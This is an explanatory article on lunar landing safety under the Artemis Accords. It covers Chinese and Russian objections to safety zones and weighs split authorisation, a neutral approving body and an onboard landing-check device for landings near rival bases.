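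China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. War on the Rocks reports that some Chinese analysts have described safety zones as a form of colonisation, and that the head of Russia's space agency compared them to the invasion of Iraq. The rhetoric reflects a fair concern that a country could surround a valuable site with zones and keep others away in practice. The Outer Space Treaty still obliges both countries to show "due regard" for other operators and to consult before causing harmful interference, but it doesn't define the term.

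### Authorisation among rival operators

Neither the Accords nor NASA's policy study requires independent authorisation from a second party before a landing near an outpost. The Accords commit signatories to develop common standards, including for landing structures. Swiney and Hernandez propose shared methods for predicting exhaust damage, which might eventually become an international standard. They also mention a simpler idea from some NASA experts, a fixed minimum distance between cargo landers and working equipment. All of these would help to decide where a lander may go.

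NASA could require split authorisation for its own flights through contracts, as it did at the space station. The company flying the lander would give one approval, and a base team with no responsibility for the schedule would give the other. Partner countries could agree to the same arrangement.

Split authorisation would be much harder to arrange for a Chinese lander near an American base, or the reverse, than for the station. The station's American and Russian partners share control of approaches, and a collision would hurt both because they also share the station. On the Moon, a rival with a veto could block access to a whole ridge by never answering. Counting silence as consent would solve that problem, but a broken radio link would then count as permission to approach. The two sides also have little contact. *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies* quotes a senior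 NASA official as saying that China and Russia had not been approached about joining the Accords, because of constraints on NASA's dealings with them.

A neutral body could grant the second approval whenever a landing met published rules on distance and flight path. Rival countries already coordinate radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, so such technical cooperation is possible. But that agency has years to settle most disputes, while a landing approval may have to change within an hour, and countries would probably resist giving an outside body a veto over their crews' landings.

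A more modest arrangement would put the second check on the lander. Every operator would publish the position of its base, the distance landers must keep from it and the hours when astronauts are outside. A separate device on each lander, with its own navigation, would block the engine's first braking burn if the planned site or flight path broke those limits. No country would need a rival's permission, and the check would work even if the two countries were not communicating. It would catch a wrong coordinate or a faulty controller, but it could not stop an operator from deliberately ignoring the limits, because the operator would own the device.
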